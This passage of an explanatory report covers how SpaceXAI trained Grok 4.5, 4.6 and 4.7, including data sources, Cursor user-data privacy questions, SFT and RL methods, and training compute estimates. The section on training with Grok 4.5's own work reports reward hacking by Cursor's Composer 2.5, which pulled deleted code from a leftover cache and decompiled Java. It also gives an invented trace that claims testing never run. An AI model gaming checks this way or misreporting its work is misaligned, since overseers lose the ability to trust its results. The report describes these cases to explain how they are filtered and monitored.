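According to alby13, Musk also said pretraining the 10T model would take about two months. If the run was properly under way on April 8 and kept to that schedule, pretraining would have ended in June, around the time of the amended prospectus. No model described as 6T or 10T had been released by early December.

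### Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3

The first chips at Colossus 2 began running around October 2025, so the site was available while xAI was preparing its two 0.5T models. Grok 4.20 entered beta on February 17, according to *Grok 4.20 pushes xAI’s truth-first bet*, an article on a little-known AI news site. The Grok 4.3 beta followed on April 17.

The little evidence available suggests that xAI pretrained Grok 4.20 somewhere other than Colossus 2. Coinlive's paraphrase of Musk's post on V9 describes the public model of the time, "V4.2", as based on an older base model called V8, with about 0.5T parameters and "operating on the Hopper architecture". Hopper is the chip generation before Blackwell and includes the H100 and H200. Colossus 1 has many of these chips, while Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 has none.

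That wording is hard to rely on. Coinlive took it from another news service, Odaily, which was reporting on Musk's post, so details may have changed. "Operating on" could also refer to the chips that run the finished model for users. If it refers to training, V8 was probably trained on Colossus 1, though xAI could have rented Hopper chips instead.

None of this would establish where xAI ran the RL. The company could have pretrained V8 at Colossus 1 and then moved it to the 110,000 GB200s at Colossus 2, which were available for about four months before the Grok 4.20 beta. In January, Teslarati wrote that xAI used both sites to "train and refine" Grok, but did not mention a version.

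Grok 4.3 has the same stated size as V8, so it may well share that base. In April, nine days before the beta began, Musk listed seven models in training at Colossus 2, and none had 0.5T parameters. This is slight evidence that Grok 4.3 wasn't trained there, since he might have been expected to list it if it was still going through RL. But he may have counted only new base models, or the training may already have finished. Musk and the company haven't said where either model was trained or refined, so the question remains open for both.

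## How were Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 trained?

Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 have the same base model, so the differences between them come from supplemental training, SFT and RL. For Grok 4.7, SpaceXAI started from a new, larger base and ran RL for longer. In its announcements and model cards (developers' reports on a model's abilities and safeguards), the company gives the order of the stages and the kinds of data, but few quantities.

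| Stage | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | V9-Medium, 1.5T parameters | Same base | New base, 2.1T parameters according to Musk |
| Supplemental training | Added Cursor's coding data | Longer run, with model-written reasoning data and an improved optimizer | Not in the announcement. Musk planned to add SpaceX engineering data |
| SFT | Cursor engineers took part | New examples from Grok 4.5, screened by model-based checks | Not in the announcement |
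| RL | Difficult, realistic tasks | Office work, coding, chip code, web development, computer-aided design | Longer run, harder tasks, many of them lasting hours |

### Pretraining Grok 4.5

According to Musk, pretraining of V9-Medium ended in May. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) lists the data as public material, data the company generated itself, and other data it has the rights to. The pretraining data ends in January 2026.

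EU law also requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. In the first version of its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), xAI selected the highest size range for each type of data: more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than 1 billion images, and more than 1 million hours each of audio and video. The real totals could be several times higher. The text includes scientific writing, legal documents, social media posts and source code. xAI also trains on users' conversations with Grok, if their privacy settings allow it.

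SpaceXAI said in its announcement that it invested in "deduplication, quality scoring, and domain-focused selection" (quoted in Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5*, 2026). Deduplication removes most of the repeated copies of web texts, such as licences and news stories, from the training data, because a model tends to memorize a passage it sees thousands of times. For quality scoring, a small model usually grades each document, and the developer drops those below some threshold. Domain-focused selection changes the mix of subjects in the remaining text. If 2% of the text is about engineering, for example, showing the model that text five times as often raises its share to about 9%.

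Training on a token takes the same computation whether or not the model learns anything from it, so better filtering can improve a model without a larger run. SpaceXAI has not published how much text it removed or what mixture of data it chose. Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* describes the datasets only as full of coding, science, engineering and math.

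### Adding Cursor's data

Cursor entered the April partnership because a shortage of computing power was holding back its own models. According to Musk, xAI's 1.5T models were already in training by then, so Cursor's data came too late for pretraining. xAI added it in supplemental training, which seems to be the stage SpaceXAI calls "midtraining" in the model card.

Cursor's *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt*, the German edition of its release page, describes trillions of tokens of training data that record how developers and AI agents work together. Public code repositories mostly contain finished programs, while a record from a code editor can also include what the developer asked for, which files the agent opened, the error it ran into and how it fixed it. A model that has to do this work can learn more from the whole sequence than from the final code.

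Musk said that adding the data at this stage was not quite as good as having it from the start. During pretraining, a model develops its general abilities from all the data mixed together. By the supplemental stage, its parameters already fit the earlier data, and large changes to them can damage what the model has already learned. Developers therefore usually make smaller changes and keep some general text in the mix. Late training does have an advantage, because less training follows that could overwrite the new material.

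"Trillions" of tokens is a lot for a supplemental stage. Two trillion would be a fifth of 10 trillion, the minimum the company reports for all its text. Cursor does not say whether the count includes repeated passes over the same records.

### SFT and RL for Grok 4.5

Cursor's engineers also worked on SFT and RL. According to Cursor, the RL tasks were difficult, realistic problems that taught the model to investigate, recover from mistakes and verify its results. SpaceXAI's model card mentions human and synthetic reward signals, meaning some scores came from people and others from software or models.

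NeuronFeed's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 to challenge enterprise coding market* reports that the company scaled up RL "with a focus on per-token intelligence". A model that gets more done with each token it writes is cheaper and faster to use. One common way to train for this is to subtract a small penalty for length from each attempt's score. If two attempts both pass the tests, one in 20,000 tokens and the other in 60,000, the shorter one scores higher, and the model learns to favor that approach. SpaceXAI has not said whether it used such a penalty.

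Between the end of pretraining in May and the release on July 8, the company had at most ten weeks for supplemental training, SFT, RL and a private beta inside SpaceX and Tesla.

### Grok 4.6: more training on the same base

SpaceXAI went back to supplemental training for Grok 4.6 and ran it longer than for Grok 4.5. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) gives the same January cutoff for pretraining but says the supplemental data runs as late as June. The company also places the model in its "1.5T-scale model family", which confirms the size Musk had given.

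The August version of the EU summary, SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), describes Grok 4.6 as a fine-tuning of Grok 4.5 that started from a Grok 4.5 checkpoint, or saved copy. It is not entirely clear whether this was the finished model or a copy from before SFT and RL. The announcement fits an earlier copy better, since SpaceXAI describes the longer supplemental run as a stronger foundation for the SFT and RL that followed. An earlier copy would also make technical sense, because a long supplemental run can undo part of what RL has taught a model.

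The supplemental data included model-generated text on reasoning and advanced technical concepts. Human authors often leave out steps they expect readers to fill in. A model can write those steps out, and the developer can keep the versions that reach a correct answer. The new model is then trained on many complete arguments, which are scarce on the web. However, training on a model's text also passes on that model's errors and habits, so the benefit depends on how well the developer selects the text. SpaceXAI says only that it curated the data.

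The company also reports using an improved optimizer, the rule that turns measured errors into changes to the parameters. A better optimizer reaches the same accuracy with less data or computation. SpaceXAI has not named the optimizer, but one candidate is Muon. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes Muon in its account of how Cursor trained its previous coding model.

Muon treats the proposed changes to a block of parameters as a matrix, or table of numbers. A few patterns of change usually dominate this matrix, and Muon rescales all the patterns to about the same size so that the model also learns from the weaker ones. Any matrix can be written as M = UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain the patterns and Σ contains their sizes. Muon replaces M with approximately UVᵀ, leaving out the sizes.

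### Training on Grok 4.5's own work

For SFT, the company had Grok 4.5 write the example solutions again. Each example is a trace, a complete record of an attempt that includes the model's reasoning, the commands it gave and their results. Grok 4.5 produced the traces at several settings for reasoning length and in several agent harnesses, which are programs that give a model tools, run its commands and return the output. Model-based checks then screened out problematic traces.

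SpaceXAI has not published an example, but a type of task that Cursor used for Composer 2.5 illustrates how the process can work. Cursor had an agent delete a feature from a working program, then asked the model to write the feature again. The program's existing tests could check the result. In an invented example, a hotel-booking program has 400 tests, and deleting the code for cancellations makes 12 of them fail.

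1. **Generating:** Grok 4.5 attempts the task eight times, which gives eight traces.
2. **Testing:** Five of the finished programs pass all 400 tests. The developer discards the other three traces.
3. **Checking:** A model reads the remaining five. In one trace, Grok 4.5 found a leftover file and copied part of the deleted code from it. In another, it reported that it had tested the program, but the record contains no such command. The developer discards both.
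4. **Keeping:** Three traces go into the SFT data. Training raises the probability of each token that Grok 4.5 wrote in them.

The new model trains only on Grok 4.5's good attempts, in this case three of the eight, so its examples are better than Grok 4.5's average output. They are probably also better than the examples used to train Grok 4.5, because only older models were available to produce those. SpaceXAI names Grok 4.3 as one source of its synthetic data.

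The example of the leftover file is based on a real case, in which Cursor found that Composer 2.5 had recovered a deleted function's signature (its inputs and outputs) from a leftover Python cache. In another case, the model decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. Both are reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. Tests alone would not have caught either case, and Cursor used AI agents to monitor the model's attempts.

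A model that checks traces can overlook the same mistakes as the model that wrote them, especially if the two are similar. SpaceXAI has not said which model did the checking, what it looked for or how many traces it rejected. It reports that the model performed strongly and behaved better after SFT, but does not compare it with a version trained on unfiltered traces.

### RL for Grok 4.6

RL can use the same kind of task, but it also trains the model on the failed attempts. Suppose the three good attempts in the example score 1 and the other five score 0. A common method subtracts the average score, 0.375, from each score, so a good attempt gets +0.625 and a bad one gets −0.375. Because of the negative scores, training also makes the choices in the bad attempts less likely. SpaceXAI has not published its exact method.

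The RL tasks for Grok 4.6 covered office work, general coding, web development, computer-aided design and kernel optimization. Kernels are the small programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip. They suit RL well because software can check that a new kernel gives the right results and measure how much faster it runs. Software can also check whether a computer-designed part has the required shape and dimensions. Office work is harder to score because no simple test can establish that a legal memo is good, so developers usually rely on people or on models that grade the work against a list of criteria.

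### Grok 4.7: a larger base and longer tasks

For Grok 4.7, SpaceXAI combined the new base with a longer RL run on harder tasks, weighted toward those that take many hours. Each change makes the other more useful. With the method just described, the model learns nothing from a task if all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, because every score then equals the average. Composer 2.5 began to solve most of its training problems during RL, so Cursor had to keep selecting and creating harder ones. A larger base can usually solve some problems on which a smaller one always fails, so it can learn from more of the hard tasks.

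Small mistakes are more likely to ruin long tasks than short ones. A model that makes a fatal mistake in 1% of its steps completes a 50-step task about 60% of the time, but a 500-step task less than 1% of the time. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten such mistakes, its success rate on the 500-step task rises to about 60%. RL on long tasks therefore rewards checking much more than RL on short tasks. This fits SpaceXAI's statement that Grok 4.7 is better at verifying its own work.

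The company also says the model handles longer context, meaning it can take more text into account at once. SpaceXAI's partner Cursor lists a standard limit of 256,000 tokens and a long option of 500,000 on its page for the model.

Training on long tasks takes a lot of computing time because scores arrive slowly. In the time one ten-hour attempt takes, the same chips could complete 120 five-minute attempts one after another. It is also hard to tell from a single score at the end which of several hundred decisions was wrong.

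Cursor worked on this second problem for Composer 2.5. If the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist but then carries on correctly, the mistake barely affects its final score. Cursor adds a hint at that point in the trace, such as a list of the available tools, and calculates the model's next-token probabilities with the hint included. It then trains the model to give similar probabilities without the hint, for that step only. Neither company has said whether they used this technique for Grok 4.7.

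SpaceXAI also trained the model to work with the harness of Grok Bot, the personal AI agent it introduced in August. The harness lets the model divide a job among several agents, which work in parallel and check one another's output (Deutscher, 2026: *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*). A model can use an unfamiliar harness by following written instructions, but practice in the real one teaches it which tools are available and when to delegate part of a job.

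### What data went into Grok 4.7?

The companies could include Cursor's data in the new base's training from the start. In its May article on Composer 2.5, Cursor wrote that it and SpaceXAI were training "a significantly larger model from scratch" on Colossus 2, using their combined data. Cursor did not name the model, but the base of Grok 4.7 fits the description better than V9-Medium, which by Musk's account finished pretraining without Cursor's data.

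But "from scratch" may only be a contrast with Composer 2.5, which Cursor built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The sentence could then refer to Grok 4.5 or to an unreleased model. If it refers to the base of Grok 4.7, it is the most direct company statement that SpaceXAI trained this model at Colossus 2.

Musk also wanted to add SpaceX's engineering data. According to Basenor's *Musk*, an article about his plans for the 2T run, the data would be added during supplemental training. It would exclude anything covered by the US export rules for military and space technology, including some of SpaceX's most sensitive material. Hong (2026) reported in *‘It will inherit your thoughts’* that Musk told SpaceX employees in August that Grok would train on the "sum total" of the company's information, including their own work. SpaceX had not said which categories of employee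 data it would use or how it would handle them.

In early September, Maren (2026), in *Grok 4.7 Is Coming Soon*, still expected the model to be trained on SpaceX data. SpaceXAI did not mention this data in the release announcement, so it is unclear how much of it, if any, was used to train Grok 4.7.

### What the company has not disclosed

SpaceXAI has not published the number of active parameters, the exact number of training tokens or the chip-hours for any of the three models, and it has not named the site where it ran SFT and RL. It also has not released versions of the models that leave out one change at a time. Without those versions, nobody outside the company can tell how much of Grok 4.6's improvement came from the supplemental data and how much from the new SFT traces, or whether the larger base or the longer RL run contributed more to Grok 4.7's performance.

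### Training on Cursor users' data

SpaceXAI's disclosures about Cursor's data changed over the summer. The EU summary of July 8 does not name Cursor, although Cursor promoted the use of its data when Grok 4.5 came out. In the model card, first published on July 14, SpaceXAI wrote that it had used "anonymized Cursor workflow data". It added the same phrase to the EU summary in August, but only to describe the extra training for Grok 4.6. It has not explained how it anonymized the data. Even without an account name attached, source code can reveal its owner through names, comments and internal addresses.

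Cursor addresses users' concerns with a setting called Privacy Mode. Cursor's help page *Privacy and data* says that code from users who turn it on is never used for training, including for Grok 4.5. The setting is on by default for teams. When it is off, Cursor may use code, prompts and editing actions to train models, according to ConductAtlas' *Cursor Data Use & Privacy Overview*. If Cursor kept its promise, the trillions of tokens came from people who had Privacy Mode off. In *Share your Thoughts on Grok 4.5!*, a discussion on Cursor's forum, one user described turning the setting off in the hope of improving future versions of Grok.

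It is less clear what these users had agreed to share with SpaceXAI, which did not yet own Cursor. ConductAtlas (2026) compared Cursor's data policy before and after an update on July 15, a week after the release of Grok 4.5. Under the old version, Cursor could share prompts and limited usage data with the provider of a model the user selected. A footnote exempted accounts created before October 15, 2025. The update removed both passages and added SpaceXAI to the list of providers whose retention policies users should consult.

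The old wording doesn't obviously cover handing over a large archive for training. But Cursor may have relied on its broader permission to train models, since it trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI. The comparison does not show that Cursor shared data from the exempted accounts.

*Warning* (Penn, 2026) advised people in June to delete confidential data from Cursor because of the acquisition. It argued that the privacy policies would let xAI take over existing user data without asking for new consent, though Penn stressed that this was not a lawyer's opinion. The purchase closed between the releases of Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7.

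The worry grew in July, when a security researcher found that Grok Build, then SpaceXAI's own coding tool, was uploading much more of customers' code than its tasks required. According to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026), the company promised to delete everything users had uploaded until then. Cursor's staff replied on the forum that Grok Build was a separate product and that the incident did not change how Cursor handled data.

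The other incident involved Cursor directly. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reports that the potential problem came up while Cursor was developing Grok Bot, in the weeks before the August launch. On its help page, Cursor does not give a yes or no answer to the question of whether Privacy Mode prevents xAI from training on Grok Bot data. It says that the setting protects code in the editor and that Grok Bot has "its own data flows". SpaceXAI could have trained Grok 4.7 on the Grok Bot harness using only invented tasks, but it has not said whether it also used customers' sessions.

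## How much training compute did the runs use?

SpaceXAI does not appear to have published a training compute figure for Grok 4.5, 4.6 or 4.7, so any figure is an estimate. Grok 4.5 probably used about 10^26 FLOP, within a factor of three, and Grok 4.7 somewhat more. By these estimates, Grok 4.5 used less compute than Grok 4 did a year earlier on an older cluster. The unreleased 6T and 10T models are the most likely to have exceeded Grok 4's training compute, but their training progress is not public.

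### Grok 4 as the reference point

Epoch AI's summary of its main findings lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The summary may be out of date, because it lists the largest known data center as having the equivalent of 700,000 H100s, while Epoch AI's page on Colossus 2 gives 1.1 million. The summary is therefore only weak evidence that no newer Grok model used more compute than Grok 4.

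The Grok 4 figure is also uncertain. Epoch AI based it on what was known about Grok 3's training and on assumptions about how much xAI had scaled that up, and it warns that xAI's public statements are often vague. Epoch AI estimates that the run cost $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

### Estimating from the hardware

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes two ways to estimate training compute. One uses the hardware and the training time:

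training compute = chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × time

Take one cluster of 110,000 GB300s at Colossus 2, which Epoch AI counts as about 278,000 H100-equivalents. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers. Assume that a training run has the whole cluster for 30 days at 30% utilization:

- Peak speed: 278,000 × 10^15 = 2.8 × 10^20 operations per second
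- Achieved speed: 2.8 × 10^20 × 0.3 = 8.3 × 10^19 operations per second
- Total over 2.6 million seconds: about 2 × 10^26 FLOP

With 8-bit numbers the peak is twice as high, so the same 30% would give 4 × 10^26. In practice the format may matter less. Ceramic's *The yield rate of large training clusters*, a blog post from an AI training company, estimates typical utilization at 40%, falling to 20% for mixture-of-experts models trained in 8-bit. Since 20% of the 8-bit peak is the same speed as 40% of the 16-bit peak, Ceramic uses the latter as its standard estimate in both cases. The calculations below use 30% of the 16-bit peak unless stated otherwise.

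The formula gives about 9 × 10^26 FLOP a month for the whole site as it stood in June. This is close to a forecast by Lee (2025) in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*. Lee calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could do 23 GPT-4-sized training runs a month, and expected Colossus 2 to more than double that by the end of 2026. That would be roughly 10^27 FLOP a month, using Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4. Lee's article is also from Epoch AI, so the match checks the arithmetic more than the inputs.

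A month on the 110,000-chip cluster equals 200 million H100-hours, about four-fifths of the 246 million that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. But the example yields only two-fifths of Grok 4's FLOP because it assumes lower utilization. Epoch AI's estimates of Grok 4's H100-hours and FLOP imply a utilization of 55 to 60% of the 16-bit peak, or just under 30% of the 8-bit peak. If xAI matched that on the new cluster, a month there would produce about 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

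### Estimating from the model

The other approach estimates pretraining compute as 6 × active parameters × training tokens. It works well when a developer publishes both inputs. Meta's Llama 3 405B has no experts, so all 405 billion parameters are active, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI, using the same approach, lists 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for the 3.1 version and labels the estimate high-precision.

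For Grok 4.5, both the active parameter count and the number of training tokens are guesses. Musk has given only the total parameter count, 1.5T, and xAI's EU summary gives the amount of training text only as "more than 10 trillion" tokens. A billion images, at an assumed 1,000 tokens each, would add only 1 trillion.

| | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 75 billion (1 in 20) | 300 billion (1 in 5) |
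| Training tokens | 20 trillion | 50 trillion |
| Pretraining compute | 9 × 10^24 FLOP | 9 × 10^25 FLOP |

The later training on Cursor's data adds little to the compute total. Cursor's *Grok 4.5 is now available!* also puts this training at "trillions of tokens", and two trillion would add 10% to the low guess and 4% to the high one.

### Why the two answers differ

The hardware example gave 2 × 10^26 FLOP, more than twice the high guess and over 20 times the low one. The hardware formula estimates what a cluster could do in a given time, while the model formula estimates what pretraining needed. A model with 300 billion active parameters would need about 120 trillion pretraining tokens to use the full 2 × 10^26 FLOP. That is a lot for a model of this size, though xAI could reach it by training on the same data several times.

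Pretraining more likely used less than a full cluster-month at 30% utilization. 110,000 chips would finish it in about 13 days under the high guess and 30 hours under the low guess.

The training dates suggest that the low guess is too low. Musk listed the 1.5T models as in training on April 8, and pretraining ended in May, so it lasted at least 23 days. In that time, even 20,000 GB300s, about the fewest that "tens of thousands" allows, would perform 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP at a very poor utilization of 11%. Grok 4.5's total is therefore probably above 10^25 FLOP, unless the run paused for much of that time or used far fewer chips during pretraining than later.

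Grok 3's estimates show a similar gap. Epoch AI used the model's training time and hardware to estimate that it took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train. If Grok 3 had 3 trillion parameters, as Musk's later statements imply, and one in eight was active, it would have needed about 200 trillion training tokens to use that much compute. Either Grok 3 used a much larger share of its parameters for each token, or hardware-based estimates for xAI's models tend to be too high. Comparing Grok 4.5's model-based estimate with Grok 4's hardware-based one may exaggerate the difference in training compute between the two models.

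### How many chips did Grok 4.5 use?

SpaceXAI's figure of "tens of thousands" of GB300s is lower than the one Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, reportedly gave at Cursor's Compile conference. Machine Heart's *Cursor Unveils 1.5‑Trillion‑Parameter Model Trained on 100K GPUs After Musk’s Acquisition* reports that he presented a model with about 1.5T parameters, pretrained on more than 100,000 GPUs and due for release within weeks. The size and timing fit Grok 4.5.

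Several explanations could reconcile the two counts. Truell may have meant the whole cluster of 110,000 chips, while SpaceXAI counted only those working on the model at one time. Pretraining may also have used GB200s from the site's first cluster, and SpaceXAI may have left those out of its count. Or Truell may have counted GPUs while SpaceXAI counted modules, since Nvidia's GB300 module holds two GPUs and 55,000 modules would contain 110,000. This is less likely because SpaceXAI wrote "GPUs".

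SpaceXAI's announcement is a better source than Machine Heart's article because the article summarizes a talk. But "tens of thousands" could mean 20,000 or 90,000. Training on 50,000 GB300s for a month at 30% utilization would take about 10^26 FLOP, close to the high guess from the model formula.

Truell also put the compute budget at 10 to 20 times that of Cursor's earlier models, according to Machine Heart. The ratio cannot be converted into a total without a FLOP figure for those models. It is also unclear whether the ratio includes the original pretraining of Kimi K2.5, the base of Composer 2.5.

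### How well did xAI use its chips?

The only reported utilization figure for xAI is around 11% "in recent weeks", from The Information. It cited a person who saw the number in an internal memo, which Business Insider had reported on earlier. A researcher at a rival company told The Information that most of xAI's competitors found it difficult to get past 40%, but called 11% appallingly low. Mujtaba's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* gives 43 to 46% for Meta and Google.

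Other outlets were citing the 11% figure by the beginning of May, so it roughly covers the weeks when xAI was pretraining the base of Grok 4.5. At that rate, the total in the example of 110,000 chips running for 30 days drops from 2 × 10^26 to 8 × 10^25 FLOP.

But the memo apparently describes all of xAI's roughly 500,000 chips rather than one training run. The Information explains that training comes in bursts, with quieter periods while researchers study the results. Suppose a third of the chips were training at 30% utilization and the rest averaged 1.5% because they were idle, under repair or running small experiments. The company-wide average would be 11%, even though the large runs were using their chips reasonably well.

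The Information does not specify whether xAI's memo measured the 11% utilization against the 8-bit or the 16-bit peak speed. If the memo used the 8-bit peak, 11% corresponds to 22% of the 16-bit peak, which is about half of Ceramic's standard rate instead of a quarter. A range of 11 to 40% of the 16-bit peak seems reasonable for Grok 4.5, and 30% could easily be too high.

### How much did RL add?

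The model-based estimates so far don't include RL. Generating a token takes about two FLOP per active parameter, and training on it takes another six, so RL compute is roughly 8 × active parameters × RL tokens. In its announcement of Grok 4.5, SpaceXAI wrote that RL covered "hundreds of thousands of tasks".

If RL used 300,000 tasks, with 100 attempts at each and 100,000 tokens per attempt, it would involve 3 trillion tokens and take 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP with 75 billion active parameters or 7.2 × 10^24 with 300 billion. That would add 20% to the low guess for pretraining compute and 8% to the high one. The number of attempts and their length are invented, and five times as many tokens would take five times the compute.

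Grok 4 suggests that RL takes a bigger share of training compute, since its RL run was about as large as its pretraining. TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier posting record benchmark scores* (2025) calls this even split a first in the industry. If Grok 4.5 was trained the same way, including RL would double the estimates of its training compute.

However, the same spending on chips can yield different amounts of FLOP. To generate each token, a chip has to read parameters and the record of the earlier text from its memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic and leaves much of its computing speed unused. If RL took as many chip-hours as pretraining but ran at a third of the utilization, it would add only a third to the pretraining FLOP. This could help explain why Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is less than 10% above its mid-2025 figure for Grok 3, although the estimates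 date from different times and Epoch AI may have revised the earlier one.

RL also had limited time. V9-Medium had already finished training with Cursor's data when Musk posted that RL would begin "in a few days", so RL had only part of the time between pretraining and release, which was at most ten weeks. It could still have used many chips during that time.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that until around September 2024, developers typically spent 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. New RL methods then made it worthwhile to spend much more on post-training. The article cites an estimate that developers could scale up this kind of training tenfold every four months, though Epoch AI did not expect that pace to last much beyond a year. For the 2026 Grok models, post-training could plausibly have added anywhere from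 a few percent of the pretraining compute to an amount equal to it.

### Bounds for Grok 4.7 and the larger models

The table applies both methods to the four model sizes. The model-based estimates cover only pretraining and use the same guesses as before, that 5% to 20% of parameters are active and that each model trained on 20 to 50 trillion tokens. The hardware-based estimates assume the chips ran at 30% of their peak 16-bit speed. The hardware scenarios are illustrative because the number of chips assigned to each run is not public.

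| Model | From the model | From the hardware | Hardware scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (1.5T) | 9 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 | 110,000 GB300s for 30 days |
| Grok 4.7 (2.1T) | 1.3 × 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^26 | 10^27 | Half of SpaceX's remaining mid-June capacity for 90 days |
| 6T model | 3.6 × 10^25 to 3.6 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 | 220,000 chips for 36 days |
| 10T model | 6 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^26 | 220,000 chips for 60 days |

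Three calculations put Grok 4.5's training compute near 10^26 FLOP: the high guess from the model, 50,000 chips running for a month at 30% utilization, and 110,000 chips running for a month at 11%. They share some assumptions, so their agreement doesn't prove the figure is right. Still, exceeding Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP would have taken all 110,000 chips about ten weeks at 30% utilization, while Musk had seven models in training at the site.

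SpaceXAI made Grok 4.6 by continuing training from Grok 4.5, so Grok 4.6's total training compute includes most or all of Grok 4.5's. Five trillion tokens of supplemental training would add between 2 × 10^24 and 9 × 10^24 FLOP, not counting SFT and RL. The total could also reasonably include the compute used to generate the example solutions for SFT, which came from Grok 4.5. In its article on GPT-5, Epoch AI raises the similar question of whether a smaller model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that generated its training data.

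The range for Grok 4.7 is much wider. The hardware scenario allows for 10^27 FLOP, twice as much as Grok 4, but a 2.1T model doesn't require that much. If the active parameters grew very little, which would fit the unchanged speed that SpaceXAI advertises, pretraining on the same number of tokens took about as much compute as before. The longer RL run would add to that. A total of 1 to 4 × 10^26 FLOP seems most plausible, but it could be higher if SpaceXAI used many more training tokens.

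The site's capacity limits how much training the 6T and 10T models could have received by early summer. According to Epoch AI's timeline, Colossus 2 had about 220,000 chips between April 6 and June 15. At 30% utilization, the chips could perform about 10^27 FLOP in total over those ten weeks. Musk reportedly expected pretraining of the 10T model to take two months. If that run had used every chip at the site for two months, it would have taken over 85% of this compute and left little for the six other models on the list.

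At 11% utilization, the whole site would have produced less than 4 × 10^26 FLOP in the same period, which is below the high guess for the 10T model alone. So either xAI achieved much higher utilization, the model needed little compute for its size, or training continued into the summer, when more chips were available. Developers usually train larger models on more data. With 2 trillion active parameters and 100 trillion tokens, pretraining the 10T model would take 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, more than double Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

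### How does this compare with rival models?

Estimates for the rivals of 2026 are even weaker than those for Grok. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, which labels each estimate by quality, has figures for an earlier generation:

| Model | Training compute in FLOP | Epoch AI's label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low-precision |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (Meta) | 5.2 × 10^25 | High-precision, preliminary |
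| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low-precision |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 4.6 × 10^26 | High-precision |

Part of xAI's apparent lead may come from differences in how Epoch AI estimated compute. It based Grok 3's figure on hardware that xAI and Musk had publicly described, but inferred GPT-4.5's from benchmark scores. Such inferences are off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch AI tests them on models with known compute. In its GPT-5 article, Epoch AI also expected GPT-4.5's training cost to be only slightly below Grok 4's roughly $500 million, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-4.5 using an eighth of Grok 4's compute.

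Epoch AI does not use benchmark scores to estimate compute for reasoning models, because these models may not follow the same relationship between compute and performance as other models. This rules out the method for Grok 4.5 to 4.7 and their main competitors.

The remaining information comes from executives' claims about other companies' models. Truell said that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were both below 2T parameters, and that only Anthropic had successfully moved to about 10T, with its Mythos series. Machine Heart notes that some observers asked for evidence. In April, Musk had put Claude Opus at about 5T, so at least one of the two executives is wrong unless they meant different versions.

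If Truell is right, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are about the size of Grok 4.5 and 4.7, so their pretraining compute would be similar under the same guesses about active parameters and tokens. A 10T Mythos model would fall in the same range as xAI's 10T model, 6 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP. These are the least reliable figures in the comparison because they combine a competitor's claim about size with guesses about everything else.

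A larger total would not necessarily mean a better model. Epoch AI judged that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but outperformed it on many useful tasks, because OpenAI had put more of its effort into post-training. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute again. These comparisons count only the final training run, and experiments can take much more compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent a total of about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024 and projected $9 billion for 2025.

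### Legal thresholds

Two laws use training compute to decide which models face extra rules. The EU AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for models that may pose "systemic risks", and California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and RL. Grok 4.5 and its successors are very probably above the EU threshold, but the estimates for Grok 4.5 fall on both sides of California's. SB 53 probably covers xAI either way, since Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok 3 as the first model in its dataset above 10^26.

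## How did the released models compare with their rivals?

Grok came closest to the leading models in August 2026, when Grok 4.6 scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmarks from the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026). This matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and was two points below the leader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The gap had widened by late November, when Grok 4.7, still the newest released Grok, scored 35 on a harder version of the index and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. SpaceXAI has charged much less per token than Anthropic and OpenAI throughout, but Grok 4.7 uses so many tokens at its highest setting that a task costs only about a quarter less than with Claude Fable 5.1, its main rival in September.

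### How the index works

The index is a weighted average of about ten tests. In June Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight to agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. It has revised the index several times since then, partly to replace tests that had become too easy. Such changes can halve a model's score even if the model stays the same, so only scores from the same version of the index are comparable.

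Some tests have right answers, but a business report can only be better or worse than another. For such work, judges compare two models' attempts at the same task, and Artificial Analysis turns the results into Elo ratings, as in chess. Under the usual Elo formula, a model rated d points above another should win this share of their comparisons:

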